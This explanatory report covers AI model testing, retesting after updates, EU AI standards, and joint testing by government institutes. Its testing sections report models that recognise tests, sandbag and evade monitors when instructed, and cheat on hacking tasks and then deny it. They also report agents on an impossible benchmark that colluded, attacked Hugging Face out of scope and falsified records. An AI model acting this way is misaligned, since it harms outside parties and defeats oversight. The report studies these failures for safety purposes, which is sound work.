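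Results then go into a report, which signatories to the EU Code must submit before release and update as risks change, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The report covers the risks, the safeguards, the model's behaviour and any outside evaluations. Readers also need to know how testers calculated their numbers. SecureBio's figure of 61 per cent, for example, excludes questions the model refused to answer, so it measures the model's knowledge and not the help a customer would receive. OpenAI keeps a public list of changes to its report on GPT-6 Astra, including a correction to some health scores after it found a mistake in the set-up.

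After the report, a developer can start with a limited release. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request (OpenAI, *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card*, 2026). A limited release gives a developer some evidence from real use while it can still change its plans. But trusted partners are unlikely to include many criminals, so an absence of misuse at this stage is weak evidence that the model won't be misused after a full release.

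### When an update needs a new test

Suppose a developer fully tests a model, releases it in March and wants to update it in June. The March results may no longer hold after the update, but repeating the whole protocol for every change would be wasteful. The developer has to ask whether the change could give the model new dangerous abilities or weaken the safeguards on those it already has.

| Change in June | Retest | What to test again |
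|---|---|---|
| New price, name or page layout | None | Nothing, if the model, its instructions and its safeguards stay the same |
| New filter or refusal training | Partial | Attacks on safeguards, plus harmless requests to detect excessive refusals |
| More computation for each answer | Partial | Dangerous capabilities, with the new limit |
| Web browsing or other new tools | Partial | Agent tasks, and attacks through instructions hidden in web pages |
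| Further training on biology data | Full for biology, partial elsewhere | Biological capability, novice trials and safeguards, with a sample of the other tests |
| A new main training run | Full | Everything |
| Publication of the weights | Full | Everything, on the assumption that users will remove the safeguards |

OpenAI's practice is roughly in line with this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) reports new results on jailbreaks, health, hallucinations and alignment for two smaller models updated in October 2026. For a life-sciences model later that month, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers a long series of biology tests as well as hacking and AI self-improvement. Extra computation is a harder case. OpenAI generally treated its safety results for GPT-5.5 as strong evidence about GPT-5.5 Pro, which spends more computation on each answer, and tested the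 Pro version separately only where it thought the difference could matter. This saves work but relies on the developer to guess in advance where the extra computation will matter.

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* has a similar shortcut. It requires independent outside evaluators to test a model unless the provider cannot find a qualified one or can show that the model is "similarly safe" to another that already complies. Comparable benchmark scores are part of the case for similarity, but SecureBio's results suggest caution in relying on them. GPT-6.2 Astra was about as capable in biology as GPT-6 Astra, with some scores slightly up and others down, yet its first variant had lost nearly all of its own refusals on one dangerous task. A provider that compared only capability scores would have missed this difference.

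Small changes can also add up. If each update only has to resemble the previous version, then after ten updates a model could differ greatly from the version that testers last examined in full. Comparing each update with the last fully tested version is safer. The developer could run a small sample of every test and repeat the full set of tests whenever a result moved by more than a margin it had set in advance.

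Some retests should follow even when the model has not changed, because a new jailbreak, a better elicitation method or a serious incident can show that an old result was too optimistic. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for almost three months when the institute published its Zero Energy results, which gave the public new information about what the unchanged model could do.

### Models that recognise a test

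These protocols assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. But a model may recognise that it is being tested, for example because the task looks artificial or the files are too tidy. This is called evaluation awareness, and it may lead the model to behave better than usual or hide what it can do. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's acknowledgement in November that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz expects evaluations to become more misleading over time, so he reads steady scores as a sign of decline.

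A simple model shows the possible size of the error. Suppose an AI misbehaves at rate q when it does not recognise a test and never misbehaves when it does. If it recognises a share a of the tests, then

observed rate = (1 − a) × q

Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found signs that GPT-6 Astra knew it was being tested in 41.1 per cent of samples at high reasoning effort. If that were the true share, and the model never deceived when it recognised a test, an observed deception rate of 1 per cent would imply a real rate of about 1.7 per cent, a tolerable error for most purposes. But a model can recognise a test without writing anything about it, so the true share could be higher. At 90 per cent, the real rate would be 10 per cent.

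Low capability scores are also open to doubt, because a model may underperform on purpose. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when told to do this, could do so without its monitors detecting it. This does not show that the model underperforms unprompted, but it does mean that monitoring would be a poor way to find out whether it does.

High scores can mislead too, because models sometimes cheat. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that when the AI Security Institute tested five frontier models for cheating on hacking tasks, all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked. A tester who records only whether the agent produced the right answer may credit it with an ability it lacks, so a person or another program has to check how the agent reached that answer.

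More realistic tests help. Tasks taken from ordinary work probably give a model fewer clues that it is being tested than puzzles written by safety researchers do. OpenAI compared its models on more than 54,000 simulated tasks based on its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent, and flagged GPT-6 Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. But a few days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a warning that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

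### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 a test caused harm outside the laboratory. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, and each agent was supposed to work alone. A fault in the benchmark made some of the tasks impossible. Agents given those tasks began looking for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for one another.

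According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents then exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about how to get a passing score. On 11 July some of them began an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and about 700 eventually took part. Their main purpose seems to have been learning how the scoring worked rather than stealing the answers. Agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks, but joined in anyway.

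The agents spent much of their effort trying to defeat a check on how they had obtained their answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never put that check in place, and the agents could have passed by cheating in a much simpler way.

METR's account also has limits. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, far too much text for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified part of the record, though only on a small scale. A great deal of evidence supports the broad outline, but the counts are estimates.

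Quality control in a benchmark is also a safety measure. An impossible task gives a persistent agent a reason to look for another way to pass, so testers should confirm that a task can be solved before they give it to thousands of agents capable of hacking the test.

### Making the tests safer

OpenAI tightened its rules for training and testing after the break-in, and again when it realised that GPT-6 Astra might reach the company's Critical level for hacking. It isolated such models more strictly, encrypted the stored copies and monitored everything agents did with tools. The monitoring system alerts staff, who can stop a job. OpenAI also paused work that did not meet the new rules. A model must now pass alignment tests before anyone at the company can use it, and wider internal use follows only after a period of restricted access.

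That last rule changes when testing has to begin. The agents that attacked Hugging Face included an internal model as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, so testing required only before public release could have come too late for some of them. A developer needs to run at least a basic set of tests before giving a new model tools and a large number of tasks.

Monitoring a model during testing may be less dependable than isolating it. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors when instructed to carry out sabotage, and in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A test environment should therefore contain the model even if the monitor misses something.

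Government testers have had accidents as well. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reported in August that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had attacked real people and organisations during hacking tests at the AI Security Institute. The institute had given the agents internet access so they would have the same tools as a real attacker. According to the institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its riskiest cyber tests, then restricted internet access, began monitoring runs as they happened and reconsidered how it designed the tests. It resumed most testing around the end of September.

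An agent with restricted internet access may be unable to look up a recent software flaw, and so fail at an attack that it could carry out in the real world. This is the under-elicitation that the EU Code tells testers to minimise. A tester can copy useful parts of the internet into a closed network, but that takes work, and the model may detect from an obviously incomplete copy that it is in a test. The stricter isolation still seems right for the most capable hacking models. Somewhat underestimating a model's ability is a smaller problem than attacking a company that never agreed to take part, provided the report states what the agents could not use.

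### Groups of agents

The break-in also showed that tests giving a single agent a single task cannot reveal how agents act together. METR found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone. Some took part in experiments that put their own tasks at risk to gather information for the others. One agent took on coordinating the others and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board.

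If customers will run a model in large groups, a protocol should test it in groups, including groups whose members are supposed to have no contact with each other. This is expensive, partly because agents that exchange messages do not behave independently. A single persuasive message can change what all of them do, so testing a thousand agents together may give little more than one observation. To estimate how often such groups go wrong, testers would have to run the whole group many times, with different mixtures of tasks and models.

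## Technical standards and their legal force

Two laboratories can test the same hiring tool for bias and reach different results because they measure bias differently. A technical standard can give them a common method. Following a standard is normally voluntary, but under EU law, a company that follows certain standards is presumed to meet the legal duties those standards cover.

### Four kinds of standard

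People use the word "standard" for documents with different purposes. A restaurant that wanted to cook chicken safely could use four kinds. A vocabulary standard would define "core temperature". A management system standard would require the restaurant to train its cooks, keep records and correct mistakes. A product requirement would set the temperature the meat must reach, and a test method would explain where to put the thermometer.

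| Kind | What it specifies | Examples for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | What terms mean | ISO/IEC 22989, on AI concepts and terms |
| Management system | How an organisation runs its work | ISO/IEC 42001, and the European standard EN 18286 |
| Product requirement | What a system must do | European drafts on logging, human oversight and cybersecurity |
| Test method | How to measure what a system does | European draft on evaluating computer vision |

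Some documents mainly help readers navigate the others. StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes a draft European report that explains key terms and how the AI Act's standards fit together. The report will contain no requirements to comply with.

Two of the best-known documents on AI risk are closest to management system standards, and neither sets a pass mark for a model. The international standard ISO/IEC 23894 adapts ISO 31000, a general risk-management standard, to AI. It offers guidance on finding, analysing and treating risks but contains no requirements for an auditor to certify. The AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is also voluntary guidance, but it was written by a government agency, NIST, rather than a standards committee. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

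### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

Companies can advertise their compliance with ISO/IEC 42001 because an outside auditor can certify it. Clause 6.1.2 requires an organisation to define a process for assessing AI risks. The process must give consistent results when repeated, consider the consequences for the organisation, individuals and society, and compare the risks with criteria the organisation has set.

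Suppose two companies sell CV-ranking tools, and each tool wrongly rejects 4 per cent of qualified applicants. One company has set its limit at 5 per cent. The other has set its limit at 1 per cent, so it records a problem and plans a correction. Both can earn the certificate, because the auditor checks whether each company followed a sound process and does not test the tools on CVs.

The certificate is still useful, since a company that keeps no records is unlikely to notice that its tool has got worse. But it is evidence about the company rather than the tool. *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, an Oxford memo by Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025), describes management system standards as governing how an organisation runs its processes overall, with risk management as only one component.

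The European Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001 could satisfy Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. It decided the standard was unsuitable because the two texts differ fundamentally in what they mean by "risk" and in the purpose of the management system. ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk much as ISO 31000 does, as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, so a late product launch counts as a risk. In the AI Act, risk means the probability and severity of harm. A management system that protects a company's objectives may therefore still not do enough for applicants rejected by the company's AI.

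### From a request to a presumption of conformity

The EU has relied on harmonised standards since 1985. Legislators write the essential requirements into law and leave the technical details to standards bodies, which are private organisations. The European Commission described the procedure in February 2026 in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

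1. **Request.** The Commission asks one or more of the three European standards bodies to write standards for particular legal requirements. For AI it asked CEN and its electrical counterpart, CENELEC.
2. **Drafting.** A committee writes the text. CEN and CENELEC had set up theirs for AI, Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), in June 2021. National standards bodies appoint its experts. Seven Commission officials had registered as observers, who explain the law but neither draft nor vote.
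3. **Public enquiry.** The national bodies invite comments on the draft. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), from the European trade union confederation, stakeholders in member countries can comment even if they do not belong to a standards body.
4. **Vote.** The national bodies vote on the final text, and CEN and CENELEC ratify it.
5. **Review.** The Commission checks the standard against the law and its own request. Its checklist asks, for example, whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether other people could reproduce the tests.
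6. **Citation.** If satisfied, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

Only the citation creates the presumption of conformity. Before a standard is cited, a provider that follows it has some evidence of good practice but no legal advantage. Once it is cited, an authority that thinks the provider has broken the law has to rebut the presumption. A provider can ignore the standard, but then it has to show for itself that it complies with the law.

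The presumption extends only to the legal requirements that the standard covers. If the European Parliament or a member state objects that a cited standard falls short of the law, the Commission can keep, restrict or withdraw the citation, and withdrawal ends the presumption.

### Forty-one months for the first standard

The Commission sent its first request for AI standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. Legislators did not adopt the AI Act until June 2024, so for the first year the committee was drafting standards for a law that could still change. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

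CEN and CENELEC missed the April deadline. The Commission updated its request in June 2025 and moved the deadline to August, which they also missed, according to European Parliament Research. Progress may have been slow partly because their joint committee, JTC 21, chose to write more of the material itself. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reported that JTC 21 had declined to develop two key standards jointly with ISO and IEC. That decision gave the committee more freedom to follow EU law, but meant it could not simply adopt an international text.

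In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to save time by skipping the formal vote on a standard if its public enquiry went well. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) called the measure exceptional and temporary. The committee would address comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard, so a flaw that commenters had correctly identified could still appear in the published text.

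The first standard to emerge, EN 18286 on quality management, apparently did not use the shortcut, since the catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists a formal vote that closed on 11 June 2026. CEN and CENELEC published the standard in July, and the Commission then cited it in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision 2026/2274. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, it became applicable on 14 October 2026, about 41 months after the original request.

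Forty-one months is slow compared with the pace of AI development, but it is less than the six years the Commission estimates a European standard takes on average, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). The original deadline allowed 23 months for a whole set of standards, in a field where experts still disagree about basic measurements. Other committees have been faster. The Commission requested standards for digital product passports in 2024, and the Official Journal of the European Union cited them in July 2026. But agreeing how to store and exchange product data is probably easier than agreeing what counts as adequate human oversight of an algorithm.

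CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced that the standard "changes everything". Its legal effect is more modest. It mainly helps providers comply with Article 17, and like ISO/IEC 42001 it concerns the organisation. A list of standards from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, shows how much was still in draft:

- risk management
- logging, transparency and human oversight
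- the measurement of bias
- cybersecurity
- the evaluation of computer vision

The maker of the CV ranker can now follow a cited standard on quality management, but it still has none for checking whether its training data are biased or whether recruiters can overrule the tool. Those duties apply from December 2027, after a postponement caused partly by the missing standards.

Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if the standards are late or inadequate. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so and preferred to fill the gaps with guidance, which carries no presumption of conformity. In October it proposed a new law on standardisation that would clarify when it can use common specifications and let companies rely on interim documents before a full standard is ready. It expects the changes to cut the average time for a standard to four years. That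 would be a real improvement, but AI can change a great deal in that time, and OpenAI released ChatGPT less than four years before the proposal.

### A code in ten months

General-purpose models have no harmonised standards, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. The Commission instead points providers to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and more than 1,000 stakeholders commented. The experts started in autumn 2024 and published the final text in July 2025.

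The Code has three chapters. The transparency chapter commits signatories to documenting their models for regulators and for companies that build on those models, and the copyright chapter commits signatories to a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The safety and security chapter, which includes the rules on evaluation, applies only to models with systemic risk.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first companies to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties but must find another way to show that it meets them.

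Commitment 8 of the Code's safety chapter is more specific about roles than about risk culture. Signatories must divide responsibility for systemic risk into four roles: overseeing it, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. They must also give the people in those roles enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture. A company could meet the first requirement by redrawing its organisation chart, but it is much harder to judge whether its risk culture is healthy. In October 2026, more than a year after the Code appeared, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offered a legal analysis of the commitment and a checklist for allocating the four roles.

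The Code gives no presumption of conformity because the AI Act reserves that effect for harmonised standards. Providers can use the Code to demonstrate compliance until a standard exists, but signing it does not by itself establish compliance. This difference is reasonable because national standards bodies never voted on the Code and no committee had to reach consensus on it. Omitting those steps made the Code faster to produce but left signatories with less legal certainty.

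### What safety frameworks leave out

The Code requires signatories with systemic-risk models to have a safety framework, and several companies already had one. Ziosi and colleagues compared the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and several safety standards from other fields.

They found that the standards describe how to look for risks, whereas the frameworks mostly start from a fixed list, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. A fixed list does little to help find new dangers, although Meta's framework provided for workshops with outside experts to identify them.

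The frameworks also rarely explained how their thresholds relate to risk. A threshold might describe a model that helps a novice make a weapon, without estimating how many novices would try or how much harm they would do. Suppose 100 people a year try to carry out some attack, and a model raises each person's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. The expected number of extra attacks is

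100 × (3 − 1) ÷ 10,000 = 0.02 a year

or one every 50 years. If safeguards stop nine in ten of those people from getting the model's help, the figure falls to one every 500 years. The model's capability is the same in both cases, so a capability threshold alone cannot distinguish them. Nor can anyone tell whether a company's "High" level for hacking is as dangerous as its "High" level for biology.

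Nobody knows the true numbers for such a calculation, and a made-up probability could give false confidence. But under the standards, companies should also record the limits of their knowledge, which the frameworks seldom did. If a company wrote down a range and the reasons for it, a reviewer could at least challenge them.

ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, allows a manufacturer to reuse the risk analysis of a similar device only after systematically evaluating how the differences could create hazards. Ziosi and colleagues could not tell whether AI companies did this when relying on results from similar models. They should, because capability scores can miss such differences, as they did when the first variant of GPT-6.2 Astra lost refusals.

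In other respects the frameworks were ahead of the standards. Some used early tests that need few resources to decide when a model needed a deeper evaluation. Some provided for outside testing, which Ziosi and colleagues rarely found in the standards. Others provided for reporting serious incidents, which the general risk-management standards did not explicitly address. Meta's framework tied its risk levels directly to decisions to stop development, withhold a model or release it, whereas ISO 31000 leaves such choices to the organisation.

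Companies can also update their frameworks much faster than ISO, which reviews its standards every five years. But the same freedom let Anthropic drop its commitment to pause, whereas no company can rewrite an international standard on its own.

Ziosi and colleagues recommend combining the two. Based on their comparison, a standard could require every developer to define risk, justify its thresholds, state its uncertainties and name the person who decides, while leaving developers free to keep changing the tests. Several of the memo's contributors work for organisations that develop or promote standards, so they could be expected to favour them, but readers can check the specific gaps they identify against the frameworks. Anthropic has since shifted towards written arguments about risk, which brings its policy closer to the justification that the standards require.

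### Who sits on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the writing of AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and make consultants name their clients.

The Commission replied that a survey of JTC 21's working groups had found that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the results are on a platform that requires a login and the Commission said it held no official statistics of its own. The total also includes "independents", and the complaint was partly about consultants whose clients are unknown.

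The number of experts is also a poor measure of their influence, because a large company can pay someone to attend every meeting for years. The EU tries to compensate with grants, which average €1.37 million a year for the consumer body ANEC and €366,000 for the trade unions' confederation. These grants cover all their standards work, not just AI. Some of this seems to help. ANEC has experts in every JTC 21 working group, and a body representing small businesses leads the group that drafts the standards on risk and quality management. But the environmental body mostly just follows the work.

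The Commission's best argument is that the committee needs the knowledge of engineers who build AI systems. The Commission rejected the rules for its own expert groups because their ban on conflicts of interest would exclude AI providers. But the committee could let providers take part and still publish who employs each participant. The code of conduct currently restricts participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation without consent.

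The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (25 November 2026) reported no maladministration. The Ombudsman was satisfied that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but suggested ways it could encourage more openness. The finding clears the Commission of breaching its obligations, though it does not establish that the committee is balanced, which outsiders still cannot check.

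### Engineers and fairness

Some questions in AI standards have no technical answer. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and the employer can interview 80 of them. Its past records suggest that 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. A tool that follows the records picks those 80 people. A tool that selects men and women at the same rate picks 40 of each, so it replaces 10 men rated as qualified with 10 women rated as unqualified. The second result may be fairer if old prejudices shaped the records, but measuring the tool more accurately cannot settle how far to trust the records.

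De Cooman's *La légitimité de la standardisation de l’équité par le Règlement (UE)* (2025) examines whether standards bodies can legitimately decide such matters. It separates procedural fairness, such as accountability, from substantive fairness, such as non-discrimination. The distinction is useful because a committee of engineers can sensibly specify which records an employer needs to explain a rejection, but has much less authority to decide which difference between men and women is acceptable.

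The Commission answers that it reviews every standard against the law, and that Parliament and the member states can object afterwards. These checks would catch a standard that plainly allowed discrimination, but they are less likely to catch a choice between two lawful measures of bias, because the Commission says it cannot interfere with the technical content of a standard that meets the legal requirements. The Commission's own checklist also calls for standards that leave companies no room for arbitrary choices, which may require the committee to make those choices for them.

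Levy and Perl's proposal that a public authority should set the acceptable failure rate would also suit this problem. The authority could publicly choose the measure of fairness and the limit, and the committee could specify how to test for them. If the authority were not ready to choose, the standard could require providers to state which measure they used and report their results on other measures.

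### Paying to read the rules

Standards bodies earn money by selling their texts, so companies and citizens may have to pay to read a document with legal effects. During the German public enquiry on EN 18286, the national standards body DIN (2026) listed the draft for sale from €149.80. At that price, ten drafts would cost €1,498, which is little for a large company but could matter to a small charity.

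The EU's Court of Justice dealt with part of this objection in March 2024. The Commission had refused to give two non-profit organisations the copies of harmonised standards they requested. As Euronews (2024) reported, the court found an "overriding public interest" in disclosure. The Commission accepts that it must disclose standards that form part of EU law, and its October 2026 proposal would create free online repositories for them.

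The Commission, however, takes the view that the ruling applies only after a standard has been cited. It argues that drafts, minutes and experts' contributions do not yet have legal effects, and that disclosing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. This may be a correct reading of the judgment, but it gives readers free access only when it is too late to change the text. The EU could make drafts free during public enquiries and compensate the standards bodies for lost sales. It already pays consumer groups and unions to take part in the same process.

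### Standardising too early

A standard can also be written too early. If a committee had written a benchmark into a standard in early 2026, the best models might have saturated it before the public enquiry ended. Companies would then have paid for an outdated test, and following the standard would still have given them a presumption of conformity.

This objection is strong against fixed tests and pass marks for general-purpose models, but much weaker against standards on record-keeping, terminology or the duties of managers, because an automatic log remains useful after the model that produces it changes. Test methods for narrow systems, such as computer vision, may also be ready sooner, because a committee can list the test conditions more completely.

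Waiting for standards also burdens providers, because each must work out for itself what the law's general phrases require, and small firms are least able to afford the lawyers. The Commission could therefore request standards for general-purpose models in stages, starting with definitions and the contents of test reports, and leave the choice of dangerous-capability tests to the Code for now.

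## Using standards and test results across jurisdictions

A European harmonised standard has its special legal effect only in the EU. A company that sells the same CV ranker in France, Singapore and the United States may have to show three times, in three formats, that the tool is fit to use. Interoperability, the ability to use one standard, document or test result under several legal regimes, would save much of that work. It has four levels:

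| Level | What it would mean for the CV ranker | What it needs | What exists for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared terms | All three countries mean the same by "AI system" | An agreed vocabulary | A good deal, including an ISO/IEC vocabulary |
| Comparable processes | One set of risk records can serve three regulators | Similar management duties, and a guide to how they correspond | ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and tables that link them |
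| Comparable measurements | An error rate of 4 per cent in Singapore would also come out at 4 per cent in Paris | The same tasks, settings and scoring rules | Trials by government institutes |
| Legal recognition | A French authority accepts the Singapore result | A law or treaty, and trust in the foreign tester | Very little |

Dhiman notes that the AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI both follow the OECD's definition of an AI system, but "risk" still means different things in the AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001. A law can recognise a standard before comparable measurements exist. Colorado's original AI Act, since replaced, let companies cite ISO/IEC 42001 or the NIST framework in their defence, although neither sets a pass mark for a model.

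### What a crosswalk keeps and loses

A crosswalk is a table that matches the requirements of one framework to those of another. Dhiman's August 2026 paper uses one to reconcile ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and the AI Act across eight areas, such as data quality and human oversight. For risk assessment, the match looks like this:

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST framework | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
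| Where it appears | Clause 6.1, plus an impact assessment | Map and Measure functions | Article 9 |
| What it covers | The organisation's management of AI | Risks in context, throughout a system's life | Each high-risk system |
| What makes a system risky | The organisation's own criteria | Measurement in context | Mostly the law's list of uses |
| Evidence | Certificate and audit trail | The organisation's own records | Technical documentation and conformity assessment |
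| Direct penalty for failure | No certificate | None | Fines |

Only the first row is a crosswalk in the usual sense. Much of the work carries over, because the same bias test on a CV ranker can support an ISO audit, a NIST risk record and an EU technical file. But an ISO certificate does not establish that a particular tool meets Article 9 of the EU AI Act. A company that read only the first row might miss this and assume that one risk assessment would do for all three.

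The frameworks can also give opposite results. A bank might measure its credit-scoring system in context and find little remaining risk, but EU law would still classify the system as high-risk because consumer credit scoring is on its list of high-risk uses. Dhiman advises companies to record each framework's result and never let a favourable measurement override a legal classification. This advice is sensible, but nobody has yet measured how much work the combined scheme saves a real company.

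More detailed crosswalks can be imprecise. In October 2023, NIST and Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, matched the NIST framework to AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework and software toolkit (NIST, 2023). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework* describes the crosswalk as a guide to how adopting one framework can help meet the other's criteria. The guide is loose because it matches NIST's broad category for evaluating trustworthiness to AI Verify items under 11 headings.

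NIST (2025) published a second crosswalk with Singapore, for generative AI, that maps individual actions. It matches 13 of NIST's suggested actions to a single AI Verify item, Accountability 9.1.1. A company that has satisfied that item cannot tell from the table whether it has completed all 13 actions or a small part of each. Neither crosswalk rates how close a match is or gives a passing score.

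A requirement can also lose its strength when it is matched to another standard. One of NIST's desired outcomes, Measure 2.6, is that an AI system "is demonstrated to be safe", with remaining risk below the organisation's tolerance. A crosswalk on NIST's website matches this to four parts of a late draft of ISO/IEC 42001, on event logs, monitoring, verification and risk assessment. All four can help show that a system is safe, but a company could do them all and find that its system is dangerous.

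Combining crosswalks makes it easier to mistake related requirements for equivalent ones. Singapore's table links several actions under Measure 2.6 to an AI Verify safety item, and the ISO table links Measure 2.6 to event logs. Someone who combined the two could conclude that keeping logs satisfies a Singaporean safety check. Crosswalks help companies find the relevant clause, but companies still have to read it.

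### One model, three testers

Governments have tried comparing measurements, which is harder than comparing documents. Ten members formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network has the same members but is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and the UK is coordinating it in 2026.

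The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the network's first joint test. Teams from Singapore, the UK and the US tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on two public benchmarks, GSM8K (school maths problems) and SQuAD2.0 (reading comprehension). The teams chose old, easy benchmarks because they wanted to study the testing rather than the model. The US team also tested the model in 14 languages, and it did best in English.

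| Team | Maths, % correct | Reading, score out of 100 | Prompts in the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 | Basic instructions, four examples |
| UK | 94.8 | 73.3 | Basic instructions, no examples |
| US | 96.4 | 82.7 | Detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning, no examples |

In maths, the model's failure rate in Singapore's first result was more than two and a half times the rate in the corrected one. The teams shared their code and transcripts and traced the differences to how a program extracted the final answer from the model's text and how much text the model could write before it was cut off. Singapore and the US had even used the same worked examples in their prompts.

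Debugging could not remove the gap in reading scores, because the teams had deliberately written different prompts and the Americans had spent extra time improving theirs. If a law had required a score of 80, the model would have passed in the United States and failed in Britain and Singapore, even though no team had made a mistake. The British and American scores were 9.4 points apart, although both teams gave margins of error of less than half a point. Such margins measure only the uncertainty within one team's method and do not account for how another team would have tested.

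A law that relied on such a score would have to specify the prompts as well as the questions. The American approach is better for finding out what a model can do, while basic instructions are probably closer to how most people would use the model.

### The same test in ten languages

The network's next exercise, which ran until early 2025, compared languages more than testers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore ran two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent and nonviolent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, and 400 of them came from AILuminate. Institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, and people who knew each language checked the answers. On average, they found 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 per cent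 of the other's.

The models were slightly less safe in most languages than in English, but some gaps were large. In Japan's own run of the jailbreak test, attacks on one model succeeded 63.7 per cent of the time in Japanese and 26.3 per cent in English. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in several other languages.

Translation caused some of the differences. An English prompt asked for help to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a word for "copy", which sounds much more innocent. Models also answered in the wrong language, and one answered more than three-quarters of Telugu prompts in English. Some Telugu answers counted as harmless only because they were gibberish.

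The human reviewers and the AI judge also disagreed, in 18.9 per cent of cases in Japanese and 15 per cent in Telugu. Typically, the tested model gave a warning followed by the harmful information, and the AI judge accepted the answer because of the warning. The human verdicts were also inconsistent. When a model gave similar answers in English and French about disabling copyright protection, the French reviewer thought them detailed enough to help a wrongdoer, but the English reviewer did not. Korea's four reviewers often disagreed with one another, and sometimes with their own earlier verdicts.

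### Agents and their tools

In July 2025 the network moved on to testing AI agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in nine languages of whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. One of the two agents behaved safely in about 46 per cent of tasks on average, and the other in about 23 per cent. An agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or being unable to complete it, so a failure did not always mean dangerous behaviour.

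The institutes had to translate the agents' simulated tools along with the tasks. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the tool, the tool could stop working, and the agent would fail for reasons unrelated to safety. The institutes also had to agree on what counted as harm, such as whether an agent should send a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

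The two AI judges disagreed with human reviewers in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the judge and the language, which was more often than in the previous exercise. They were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin both were stricter than the reviewers. Using the same judge everywhere therefore does not make scores comparable, because its bias can change with the language.

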